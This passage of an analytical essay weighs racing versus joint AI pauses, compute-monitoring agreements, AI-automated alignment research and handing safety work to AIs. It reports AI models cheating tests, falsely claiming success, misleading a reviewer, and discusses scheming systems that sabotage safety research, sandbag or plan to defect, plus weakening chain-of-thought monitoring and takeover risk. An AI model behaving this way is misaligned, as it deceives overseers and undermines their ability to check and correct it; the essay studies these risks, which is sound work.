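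Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the broader argument for racing. It assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that some other country is racing or will. They illustrate it with these payoffs, of which only the order matters:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
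|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **You race** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, racing pays more, although both sides would be better off if neither raced.

They reply that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including for the winner. Misaligned AI might seize power, or a small group might misuse an obedient system. A country that expected to lose the race might start a war first. Rapid disruption might cause societies to collapse, or people might gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one is little reason to reject the others. Some could arise long after AGI exists, so on the rate-race view the winner would still have most of the safety work to do.

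Suppose the payoffs are real quantities and any race carries a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing. Racing alone is then worth 2.4 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing against a racer is worth 1.2, which is still better than the 0 from holding back alone. The best choice now depends on the rival, and restraint is better if the rival is more than two thirds likely to hold back.

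Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They add that by deciding to race, a country makes its opponent more likely to race too. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Yet he agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. These are strong objections to racing for a decisive victory, but they don't show that a country should give away a lead it already has.

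### AI 2040's Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's detailed proposal for a joint slowdown, published in July 2026. Like Greenblatt's Plan A, it relies on international cooperation and gains about ten years. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay would give society time to solve the problems that superintelligence brings.

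The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if both are trying to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two countries can jointly control the supply of new ones. They can find existing chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres. The countries then move nearly all chips into licensed data centres, where each can inspect the other's work.

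The AI Futures Project thinks this could cover 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts. They then use those systems under tight security for several years to work on alignment.

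The plan still calls for urgency, because arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, hidden compute becomes more useful with time, and better algorithms may one day let people train dangerous systems on ordinary hardware. It therefore treats the agreement as a lead that two countries jointly hold over their own future systems and must spend within a decade or two.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, while people kept access to current safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without risks such as human extinction. Having no set end date suits someone who can't tell how far away the safety bar is, but the agreement has to survive until the bar is met, however long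 that takes.

### How long a joint pause can hold

If neither country cheats, a joint pause can reduce risk far more than a pause by the leader alone. Gan finds that if safety research continues during the pause, 24 months of pausing lowers the global risk from 80 percent to 7 percent, and 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent. These figures again assume that the first country to complete its takeoff ends the danger for both. If each country has to complete its own takeoff, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

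The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but compute keeps growing. A country that starts to cheat later therefore has more compute to cheat with and catches up sooner:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 |

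The last column treats cheating as a gamble. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from an agreement that both sides keep, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 from an open race, which follows if the other side discovers the cheating in time and restarts. At the beginning, a 32 percent chance of discovery within 12 months is enough to deter cheating, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of discovery.

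But faster monitoring takes more resources. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces this gain by 27 times the monthly discovery rate. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if the rate is at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Even the highest such rate deters cheating only while catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, so the agreement can hold until month 18.9.

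If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could hold until at least month 31.8. If it were twice as expensive, no agreement could start. With a two-month delay between discovering a violation and restarting, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, the agreement can hold until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

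A lead runs out sooner when the rivals have similar compute. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months, so no agreement between them can start at the monitoring costs Gan assumes, though one can if those costs are halved.

Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, assuming a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in an open race. At the scenario's own risk of 80 percent, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the follower would know it. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. So an agreement that both governments want may not be possible until some safety research has been done.

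Deterrence is also weaker than prevention. A country that cheats anyway at the start of the pause has a 68 percent chance of success. Lowering that chance to 5 percent would require a rate of 0.25 discoveries per month, about 4.5 times the rate that the countries in Gan's example would pay for.

The five-year pause in AI 2040 is far longer than Gan's 18.9-month limit, but that limit assumes that compute doubles every six months. In AI 2040, compute doubles only every one to three years during the pause. For two equal rivals, if a 12-month lead is decisive, Gan's formula gives a limit of 12.4 months with six-month doubling and 22 to 60 months with the slower growth, so a five-year pause is just possible at the slowest rate. If compute stopped growing, catch-up time would stop falling unless better algorithms kept reducing it. Negotiators who want a long pause should therefore try to limit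 the growth of compute as well as its use.

### The case against joint restraint

To address compute overhang, the AI Futures Project proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where each country could destroy the other's if it detected a violation. Each side's chips would also stop working unless they regularly received coded messages from the other.

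Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that this threat would work. By 2033, AI 2040's extra compute would make a runaway burst of AI progress about 25 times faster, and by 2040 about 600 times. The burst might be over in days, before anyone had confirmed the violation and destroyed the data centres. A government might also decline to carry out the threat for fear of losing its own data centres and eventually much of its economy. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages the initial attack, but here it would discourage a country from punishing the cheat.

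Forethought also points out that the plan would strengthen China, which would go from having about a tenth as much compute as the United States to more than half as much, and would have access to all published algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States would have given up its lead and might face a faster race than the one it had avoided.

The core of the strongest case against restraint is that a rival that keeps developing AI can undo most of what a unilateral pause achieves. A joint pause that fails may be worse than no pause. Slowing frontier development may also hold back safety research, and it postpones medical and economic benefits.

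The case for attempting an agreement is stronger when the risk without one is higher. As an invented example, suppose that risk is 10 percent, and that a successful agreement would lower it to 2 percent while a failed one would raise it to 40. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 21 percent. If the risk is 75 percent without an agreement, 7 percent with a successful one and 90 percent with a failed one, an attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 82 percent. Semafor reports that accelerationists dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. A low estimate of the danger is enough for them to reject Plan A, even if they aren't certain.

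Forethought remains sympathetic to the plan. It leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories first, and letting capability grow slowly through better software. Countries could add compute later if they needed it, but few would agree to destroy it once it existed. The disadvantage is that better software is easier to leak to secret projects, and may produce systems whose reasoning people can't read.

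Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the plan explains how to monitor compute and enforce a stalemate but includes no procedures for making decisions. This gap matters most if safety is a continuing race, because the two countries would have to agree repeatedly on how fast to raise the ceiling, and inspections can't settle that question.

### Where restraint stood in December 2026

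Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September essay. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". On 1 December, Lifland still said that the United States should try to negotiate an international slowdown. Kokotajlo had told Axios in July that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

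The companies were more receptive. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal. These commitments would give evaluators the access to confirm that a company has slowed down, but they don't oblige any company to do so.

In Part 2, Amodei discussed legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. According to thezvi, Amodei presented five elements as the minimum for an effective law. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but criticizes it for saying little about international coordination.

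The monitoring equipment for AI 2040's data centres would take one to two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten, while the American lead allows a halt of about a year. If the United States waits until a pause to start work on verification, it could use up its whole lead before it can offer China an agreement that either side could check. It can develop the equipment now, while AI development continues at full speed, without giving up any of its lead.

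## Speeding up safety research with AI

A pause or slowdown gives researchers more time to learn about safety, and AI could help them learn more in the time they have. But AI that speeds up safety research will usually speed up capability research too, so a decision-maker has to compare the two effects.

In the invented examples, safety research normally adds 10 units a year to S. In the threshold problem, S starts at 40, the fixed bar S\* is 100, and dangerous capability is four years away. In the rate race, capability progress raises R by 15 units a year. Suppose AI makes capability research five times as fast. Dangerous capability then arrives in 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years, and R rises by 75 units a year. The outcome depends on how much faster safety research becomes:

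| Speed of safety research | Speed of capability research | S when dangerous capability arrives | Pause needed (threshold) | Yearly change in safety margin (rate race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 40 + 4 × 10 = 80 | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 years | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| 5 times | 5 times | 40 + 0.8 × 50 = 80 | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 years | 50 − 75 = −25 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 40 + 0.8 × 100 = 120 | None | 100 − 75 = +25 |
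| 2 times | 5 times | 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 56 | 44 ÷ 20 = 2.2 years | 20 − 75 = −55 |

If safety and capabilities research both speed up fivefold, S is still 20 units short when dangerous capability arrives, because safety researchers work five times as fast for a fifth of the time. But closing that gap then takes about 5 months instead of 2 years. In the rate race, the same speedup makes safety fall behind five times as fast, so people have less time to notice and respond.

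If AI speeds up safety research tenfold, S clears the fixed bar without a pause, and in the race it pulls ahead for as long as those rates hold. If AI only doubles the speed of safety research, clearing the fixed bar requires a slightly longer pause than it would have without AI, and the gap in the race widens eleven times as fast.

At normal speed, S takes six years to rise from 40 to 100, and capability takes four years to become dangerous. If AI speeds up safety research by a factor of f and capability research by a factor of g, the pause needed is therefore

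6 ÷ f − 4 ÷ g years.

No pause is needed if f is at least 1.5 times g. Safety keeps up in the race under the same condition, but only because 6 ÷ 4 and 15 ÷ 10 happen to be equal.

The advantage has to last much longer in a race than on the threshold view. With a tenfold speed-up, S reaches 100 after about seven months, and on the threshold view it doesn't matter if the speed-up then fades. Suppose that in the race, safety research drops from ten times its normal speed to five times after two years. The surplus of 50 units then shrinks by 25 a year and is gone two years later.

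### The case for putting AI to work on safety

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, AI that people can already use safely helps them make more capable AI safe. He wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or help restrain it.

He argues that AI may soon supply huge amounts of fast labour for capability research. If human speed still limits safety research, people will probably lose control of AI unless the safety problem is fairly easy or they hold capability back. Under the invented figures, if capability research speeds up fivefold and safety research doesn't speed up, the threshold problem needs a pause of 5.2 years and the race gap widens by 65 units a year.

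Besides alignment research, Carlsmith proposes using AI to improve cybersecurity, watch for AI systems acting outside human control, and forecast risks. AI could also help countries negotiate a slowdown and verify that others are keeping to it. Some of this work raises S, some reduces the hazard of a given system, and some slows the growth of capability.

He hopes for what he calls a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can greatly improve safety but, given the safeguards in place, cannot overpower humanity. If people can hold capability back for only a limited time, they would do well to do it in that range. But the range might not exist, or developers might pass through it too quickly. A range that takes six months to cross at normal speed takes about five weeks at five times that speed.

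In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith says that he works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. His position differs sharply from that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's leaders. As he understood their view in early 2024, they thought people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment, which would probably require a long global pause.

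### What could make safety research lag or lead

AI improves fastest at work that people or computers can check. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds of research. In "number-go-up" research, researchers check whether a score improved. In normal science, they can test a hypothesis with experiments or check a proof. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and people have a poor record of agreeing on that.

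A lot of capability research consists of raising a measurable score. Much alignment research is normal science, but some of it is conceptual. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. A capability researcher can train a model, measure its performance and try again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, but can't safely test this by giving it the chance. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the powerful system.

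Errors in that judgment can cancel a large speed-up. Suppose AI makes safety research ten times as fast in the invented example, but 40 percent of its findings are wrong and nobody notices. Developers think S is growing by 100 units a year when it is growing by 60. In the race, they believe they are pulling ahead by 25 units a year while they are falling behind by 15. In the threshold problem, they count 120 units when dangerous capability arrives but have only 88. The advantage disappears once a quarter of the findings are wrong.

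Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining results that share a flaw. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20 percent chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, the system has about a 0.03 percent chance of passing all five. If there is a 10 percent chance that a shared flaw makes every test useless, the system passes all five at least 10 percent of the time, over 300 times as often. AI researchers that had the same training could easily share such a flaw.

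The need for human judgment limits speed as well as reliability. Suppose people must do 20 percent of safety work and 5 percent of capability work themselves, and AI does the rest ten times as fast. Safety research then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 10) = 3.6,

and capability research by a factor of 6.9. Even infinitely fast AI could not make safety research more than five times as fast, while capability research could become 20 times as fast. Programmers know this effect as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already met it, because human review of code now holds back its work.

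In Gan's scenario, moving all compute into safety research gives it 20 times its usual share but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Only half of learning needs dedicated compute, and that half grows with the square root of the share. A fivefold speed-up would take 81 times the usual share, which is more than all the compute available. Reserving a minimum share of compute for safety is useful, but it can't speed up safety research enough to match a large AI speed-up of capability research.

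In Gan's pessimistic baseline, a month of safety research adds only as much knowledge at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. Capability research becomes 28 times as fast over the same period. AI makes it ten times as fast, and the rest of the speedup comes from growing compute. Gan chose these assumptions for illustration, so they are not evidence that safety will lag.

By his equations, if safety research ran just over three times as fast throughout the takeoff period, the hazard would stay within his monthly limit without any delay, and the risk of catastrophe would be about 11 percent instead of 75. If AI instead sped up safety research only in step with capability research, reaching a tenfold speed-up by the end, the risk would be about 41 percent. The tenfold speed-up reduces the risk less because most of it comes in the last few months, when the systems are already dangerous.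 Both results assume that all safety knowledge carries over to later systems.

AI labour could speed up safety research more than capability research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than people to work on them, so there would be plenty of work for AI to do. Some alignment experiments are also small and cheap, whereas capability research may have to wait for enormous training runs.

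### Can untrusted systems do the safety work?

The best-known objection to this plan is that it is circular, because developers need aligned AI to do alignment research safely but need the research to align the AI. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call this an "ordering error" and say the plan never explains where the alignment comes from.

Carlsmith replies that, to get started, developers need only an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building such an AI could still be too hard, but it can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could align the superintelligence could also align the weaker system.

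He also argues that developers can use a system without trusting its motives if it has no way to overpower people. Safety then depends on containment, which failed at several companies in 2026.

Another reply is that people can check the work instead of trusting the AI that produced it. An experiment that other researchers can repeat, or a proof that a computer can check, is useful whoever produced it. Carlsmith would start with a large amount of such research and use the results to supervise conceptual work better. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that even normal science depends heavily on conceptual progress. If so, developers may not be able to automate the easily checked research first and leave the hard judgments until later.

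The objection is hardest to answer if AI systems are scheming, meaning that they secretly pursue their own goals. They might sabotage safety research while doing capability research well, or pretend to be less able than they are. Carlsmith sees three possibilities:

- scheming may not arise in the systems that developers want to use;
- developers may detect or prevent it;
- developers may get good research even from systems that scheme.

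He calls the last option "quite scary", because it would rely almost entirely on checking the work.

The independent checks proposed in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* are another possible safeguard. The essay predicts that no model at roughly human level could defeat half a dozen of them at once, but acknowledges that relying on them largely means giving up on strong, principled arguments that a system is safe.

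Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside and still find a serious problem. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps people assess whether the next one is safe. Even an honest AI could produce a convincing but wrong assessment, for several reasons:

- training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch;
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't expect, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test;
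- the volume of research may be too large for people to see how the results depend on one another;
- some arguments about superintelligence may be too difficult for any human to follow.

They cite early signs of the problem. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch many such errors easily, but may find them harder to catch on more difficult tasks.

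The objection that using AI to make AI safe is circular is therefore weak when AI runs experiments that people can check, and much stronger when AI decides whether its successor is safe. If safety is a fixed bar, people have to get that decision right only until the bar is met. In a continuing race, they have to keep getting it right as the research becomes harder to check, so they also have to keep getting better at checking it.

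### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

There is good early evidence that AI can do research that people can check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, work on one alignment failure at a time for up to 48 hours. After other agents had surveyed the literature, each of the five proposed a training method and described it in writing, and a monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a small model. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

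In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score on deception and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The comparison used 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

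The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good that method is. The study therefore shows that agents can search many methods cheaply, but it doesn't show that they are better researchers. Running the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for training.

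Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. But people had chosen the failures and tests, and that choice mattered because when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

The check for damage to other abilities was also fairly loose, because the tests were so small that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before the check would reject a method. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A developer might not accept such a loss in a commercial product.

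A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating agents reran the same method to try for a better score, but some tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, though, so the result is only weak evidence about scheming systems.

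Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods, and its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. This suggests that some alignment work needs very little data, at least when a model has already had some alignment training.

### Where agents still fail

Agents did much worse when they had to decide what counted as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when data in tables has changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for using AI models, and extra money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as if reviewing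 it for a leading conference.

The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found some minor results interesting. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small and weak experiments. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Each agent used less than half of its budget for AI models.

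The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the papers were never accepted in fifteen rounds of self-review, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar results.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Stronger models have since appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

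These failures would also slow open-ended capability research. How much that matters depends on how far capability can advance through work with a clear score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If it can advance a long way, agents like these would speed it up while people would still have to work on the hardest safety questions themselves. Carlsmith agrees that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, which is one reason he still thinks restraint is extremely important.

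### What the companies report about their own research

Only the companies can observe how much AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says public benchmarks can't show the speedup. One benchmark tests whether AI can reproduce published research, given the original code and data. The best systems' scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later, but reproducing a result is much easier than choosing a question worth answering.

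All the company figures that follow are self-reported. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the company's code, but that doesn't show how much faster its research has become. If writing code used to take 40 percent of researchers' time, and AI now does 80 percent of that work instantly, research becomes only about 1.5 times as fast. The time people spend reviewing the code would reduce that gain.

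OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern". According to Fortune (2026), the company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it hopes to have an automated researcher that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active researcher at the company reached a record in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that compute also increased substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from AI agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Most agents wrote code, ran evaluations or fixed technical problems, and did little high-level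 planning.

None of these figures compares the speed-up of safety research with that of capability research. A company that expects AI to solve its safety problems should publish an estimate of each speed-up and report how much human checking the safety work needs, because unchecked findings may add less to S than they appear to.

### Should capability advance faster so that AI can help?

Some people argue that faster capability progress is good for safety because AI that can help with safety research arrives sooner. To test this, suppose AI that makes safety research five times as fast would normally arrive in year 3, a year before dangerous capability. For simplicity, suppose it doesn't speed up capability research. The fixed bar is 100, and S starts at 40.

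| Pace of capability research | Helpful AI arrives | S at that point | Dangerous capability arrives | S at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal throughout | Year 3 | 70 | Year 4 | 120 |
| Twice as fast throughout | Year 1.5 | 55 | Year 2 | 80 |
| Twice as fast until helpful AI arrives, then much slower | Year 1.5 | 55 | Year 4 | 180 |

Doubling the speed of AI development throughout turns a comfortable margin into a shortfall of 20, even though helpful AI arrives 18 months earlier. This happens because researchers have half as many months at every level of capability, including the levels at which AI helps them most. If AI's help depends only on its capability, moving faster at every level always leaves researchers with less safety knowledge when AI becomes dangerously capable.

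Hurrying works much better if developers then slow down. Developers who do both spend two and a half years with helpful AI instead of one. This is also the best of the three plans if a rival is already on course to reach dangerous capability in year 4, provided that the rival doesn't speed up in response.

On the threshold view, the argument for hurrying holds if helpful AI arrives before dangerous AI and developers then slow down. Weak safety early on does no harm on this view, because the level of safety matters only when capability becomes dangerous.

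On the rate-race view, early shortfalls matter too. If R also starts at 40, it reaches 85 by the time helpful AI arrives. S is then 15 units short at the normal pace, or 30 units short if capability research has gone twice as fast. If developers then stop capability research, AI-assisted safety research closes the 30-unit gap in about seven months, but people are less safe until it closes.

AI would probably speed up capability research too. If capability research ran at five times its normal pace, R would rise by 75 units a year and S by only 50, so helpful AI would make matters worse unless developers held capability back. The rate-race case for hurrying therefore also requires that a larger shortfall in the meantime is tolerable and that safety research can keep up with R for as long as capability grows.

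The experiments give only limited support for advancing AI capability faster. Agents built on existing models can already do useful safety work that people can check, so developers can do much more of it without stronger models. Open-ended research may need stronger models, which is the better reason for wanting them. But Carlsmith warns that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards danger and promises to brake at the last second.

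## Judging whether the dangerous period is over

If safety is a fixed bar, people can eventually stop guarding against AI. Most writers who expect this think it will happen after the handoff, when people entrust AI with keeping its successors safe. If safety is a race, the work continues after the handoff, and what matters is whether the remaining danger shrinks fast enough.

### Handoff as an end point

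The alignment roadmap published alongside *AI 2040* leads up to a handoff to AIs. It assumes much less time than the main scenario, with a responsible company 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. The company gets as much safety work as it can from systems it doesn't fully trust, then pauses, spends most of its lead making those systems trustworthy, and hands over to them. The people at the company then no longer need their own strategy, because the AIs have one. Greenblatt and his co-author call the roadmap a rough draft, and think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of a plan with so little time.

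In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt describes AIs that would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with dangers from outside the project, and decide how fast to advance. He hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", where an AI is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. The first system then doesn't have to be perfect. Given a good start, he guesses that the AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with only about a month of lead, though he would much prefer more time before the handoff.

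For Greenblatt, only the human share of the work ends there, and he doesn't claim that the danger does, because the AIs still have to keep every later generation aligned. Gan's baseline, by contrast, includes no hazard after the takeoff period.

This difference changes the risk estimates for a pause. Suppose the AIs have a 10 percent chance of failing later, even after a successful takeoff. The 40 percent risk that Gan gives for a 12-month pause then becomes 46 percent, and the 2 percent for his most cautious learn-then-replay policy becomes about 12 percent. The increase is larger for the cautious policy because it is more likely to reach a successful takeoff, so more of its outcomes depend on how the AIs behave after the handoff.

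Greenblatt calls the remaining work the "deference-goodness tax", which is the effort needed to stay in the basin as a share of the effort that goes into capability. If a stage of development would take two months without the tax, and progress is proportional to effort, a 50 percent tax extends it to three months, so a one-month lead is just enough. A 1,000 percent tax, which he doesn't rule out, extends it to 22 months.

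He expects the tax to become small eventually, and then the problem would behave like a threshold problem. Until then, the AIs can gain time by making deals with rivals or by helping governments slow those rivals down. If the tax stays high, the AIs are in a rate race of their own, and people may be too slow to help them.

### Does trust survive each new generation?

An AI that keeps its successors safe has to succeed in every generation. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of producing an untrustworthy successor, the chance that every successor is trustworthy is 90 percent over 10 generations and 37 percent over 100. The hope behind the basin is that the failure rate falls. If it starts at 5 percent and halves with each generation, the chance that no generation ever fails is about 90 percent, although the early generations are riskier.

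Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but less confident that developers can reach it. He would hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, because more capable systems are harder to check and more likely to scheme. He suggests aiming for AIs whose judgment matches that of the top human safety researchers through the equivalent of decades of work. He admits that those researchers disagree strongly about what to do, but thinks AIs could settle many of the disagreements by gathering evidence.

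He treats scheming as a separate problem. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one contributor imagines a system that does six-month tasks safely but plans to defect once it is responsible for creating its successor. Developers could not use its perfect record on ordinary work to predict its behavior on the task that matters most. The contributor thinks developers might detect such a plan in the system's thoughts. This would require monitoring that keeps working as capability grows, but chain-of-thought monitoring became less reliable with Astra.

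Some of the work also has no answer that people could check. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors says that by the epilogue people should mostly leave hard questions to AIs, which might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all of them. The same author agrees that making AIs that competent may be very difficult, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully. This is a serious gap, because the plan ends with AIs deciding such questions.

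### Rivals, misusers and later inventions

A trustworthy AI at one company doesn't make other companies' systems safe. The AIs in Greenblatt's handoff would also have to handle misaligned AI elsewhere, hostile states, terrorists, and dangers unrelated to AI. He notes that outside threats might sometimes justify advancing capability beyond the level at which the AIs can be confident of their own alignment. So pressure from rivals could undo the trust that made the handoff possible.

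The roadmap describes four ways this stage could end well. The leading project could find an alignment method that needs little extra time or resources and give it to everyone, outrun its rivals, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. Sharing a more demanding method wouldn't work, because a rival in a hurry wouldn't use it.

The number of groups that can build dangerous systems matters as much as how careful each one is. Suppose the hazard from each group halves every ten years, but the number of groups doubles every five. The total hazard then doubles every ten years, even though every group is becoming safer.

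A later invention could cause this kind of spread. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one critic argues that researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controls on large data centres wouldn't stop people from using it. The critic would restrict the sharing of AI research. Another commenter replies that if the American and Chinese governments both had such an algorithm, each could run it secretly. An agreement would then hold only if each feared the technology enough not to use it even when nobody could check.

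How soon this becomes a problem depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms halve that number every year. After ten years it needs about 100 chips, and after 17 years it needs one. A third commenter estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which an agreement could limit. If the limit cut progress to a tenth of its pace, reaching 100 chips would take a century.

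### The case for permanent vigilance

Bostrom gives a more general version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One of his examples is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials.

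Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things nearly everyone condemns. The world also has no effective way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that someone would use a terrible weapon. Clearing the safety bar for AI would end the danger only if it also changed that condition. A trusted AI could perhaps change it by preventing misuse or enforcing agreements, but it would have to keep doing so.

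One reply is that the urn might contain no black balls, or that people might eventually finish drawing from it. They would finish at Cotton-Barratt's technological maturity, the point at which nothing is left to discover. Nobody knows how far away that point is or what people would invent before reaching it.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord takes a position between the threshold and rate-race views. He thinks the dangerous period can end, but that the safeguards against future dangers have to last. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and the risk from unaligned AI alone at about one in ten. He wants humanity to reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, by surviving the present dangers and building those safeguards.

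### How fast the hazard has to fall

A low risk can still add up to near-certain catastrophe if it never falls. If a hazard starts at some level and falls smoothly, halving at regular intervals, its total for all time is

starting hazard × halving time ÷ 0.693.

If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade, the total hazard over all future years is 0.01 × 10 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.144. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is then about 13 percent (1 − e^(−0.144)).

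| Hazard | Chance of catastrophe in 100 years | In 1,000 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent a year, constant | 10 percent | 63 percent | certain |
| Starts at 1 percent, halves every decade | 13 percent | 13 percent | 13 percent |
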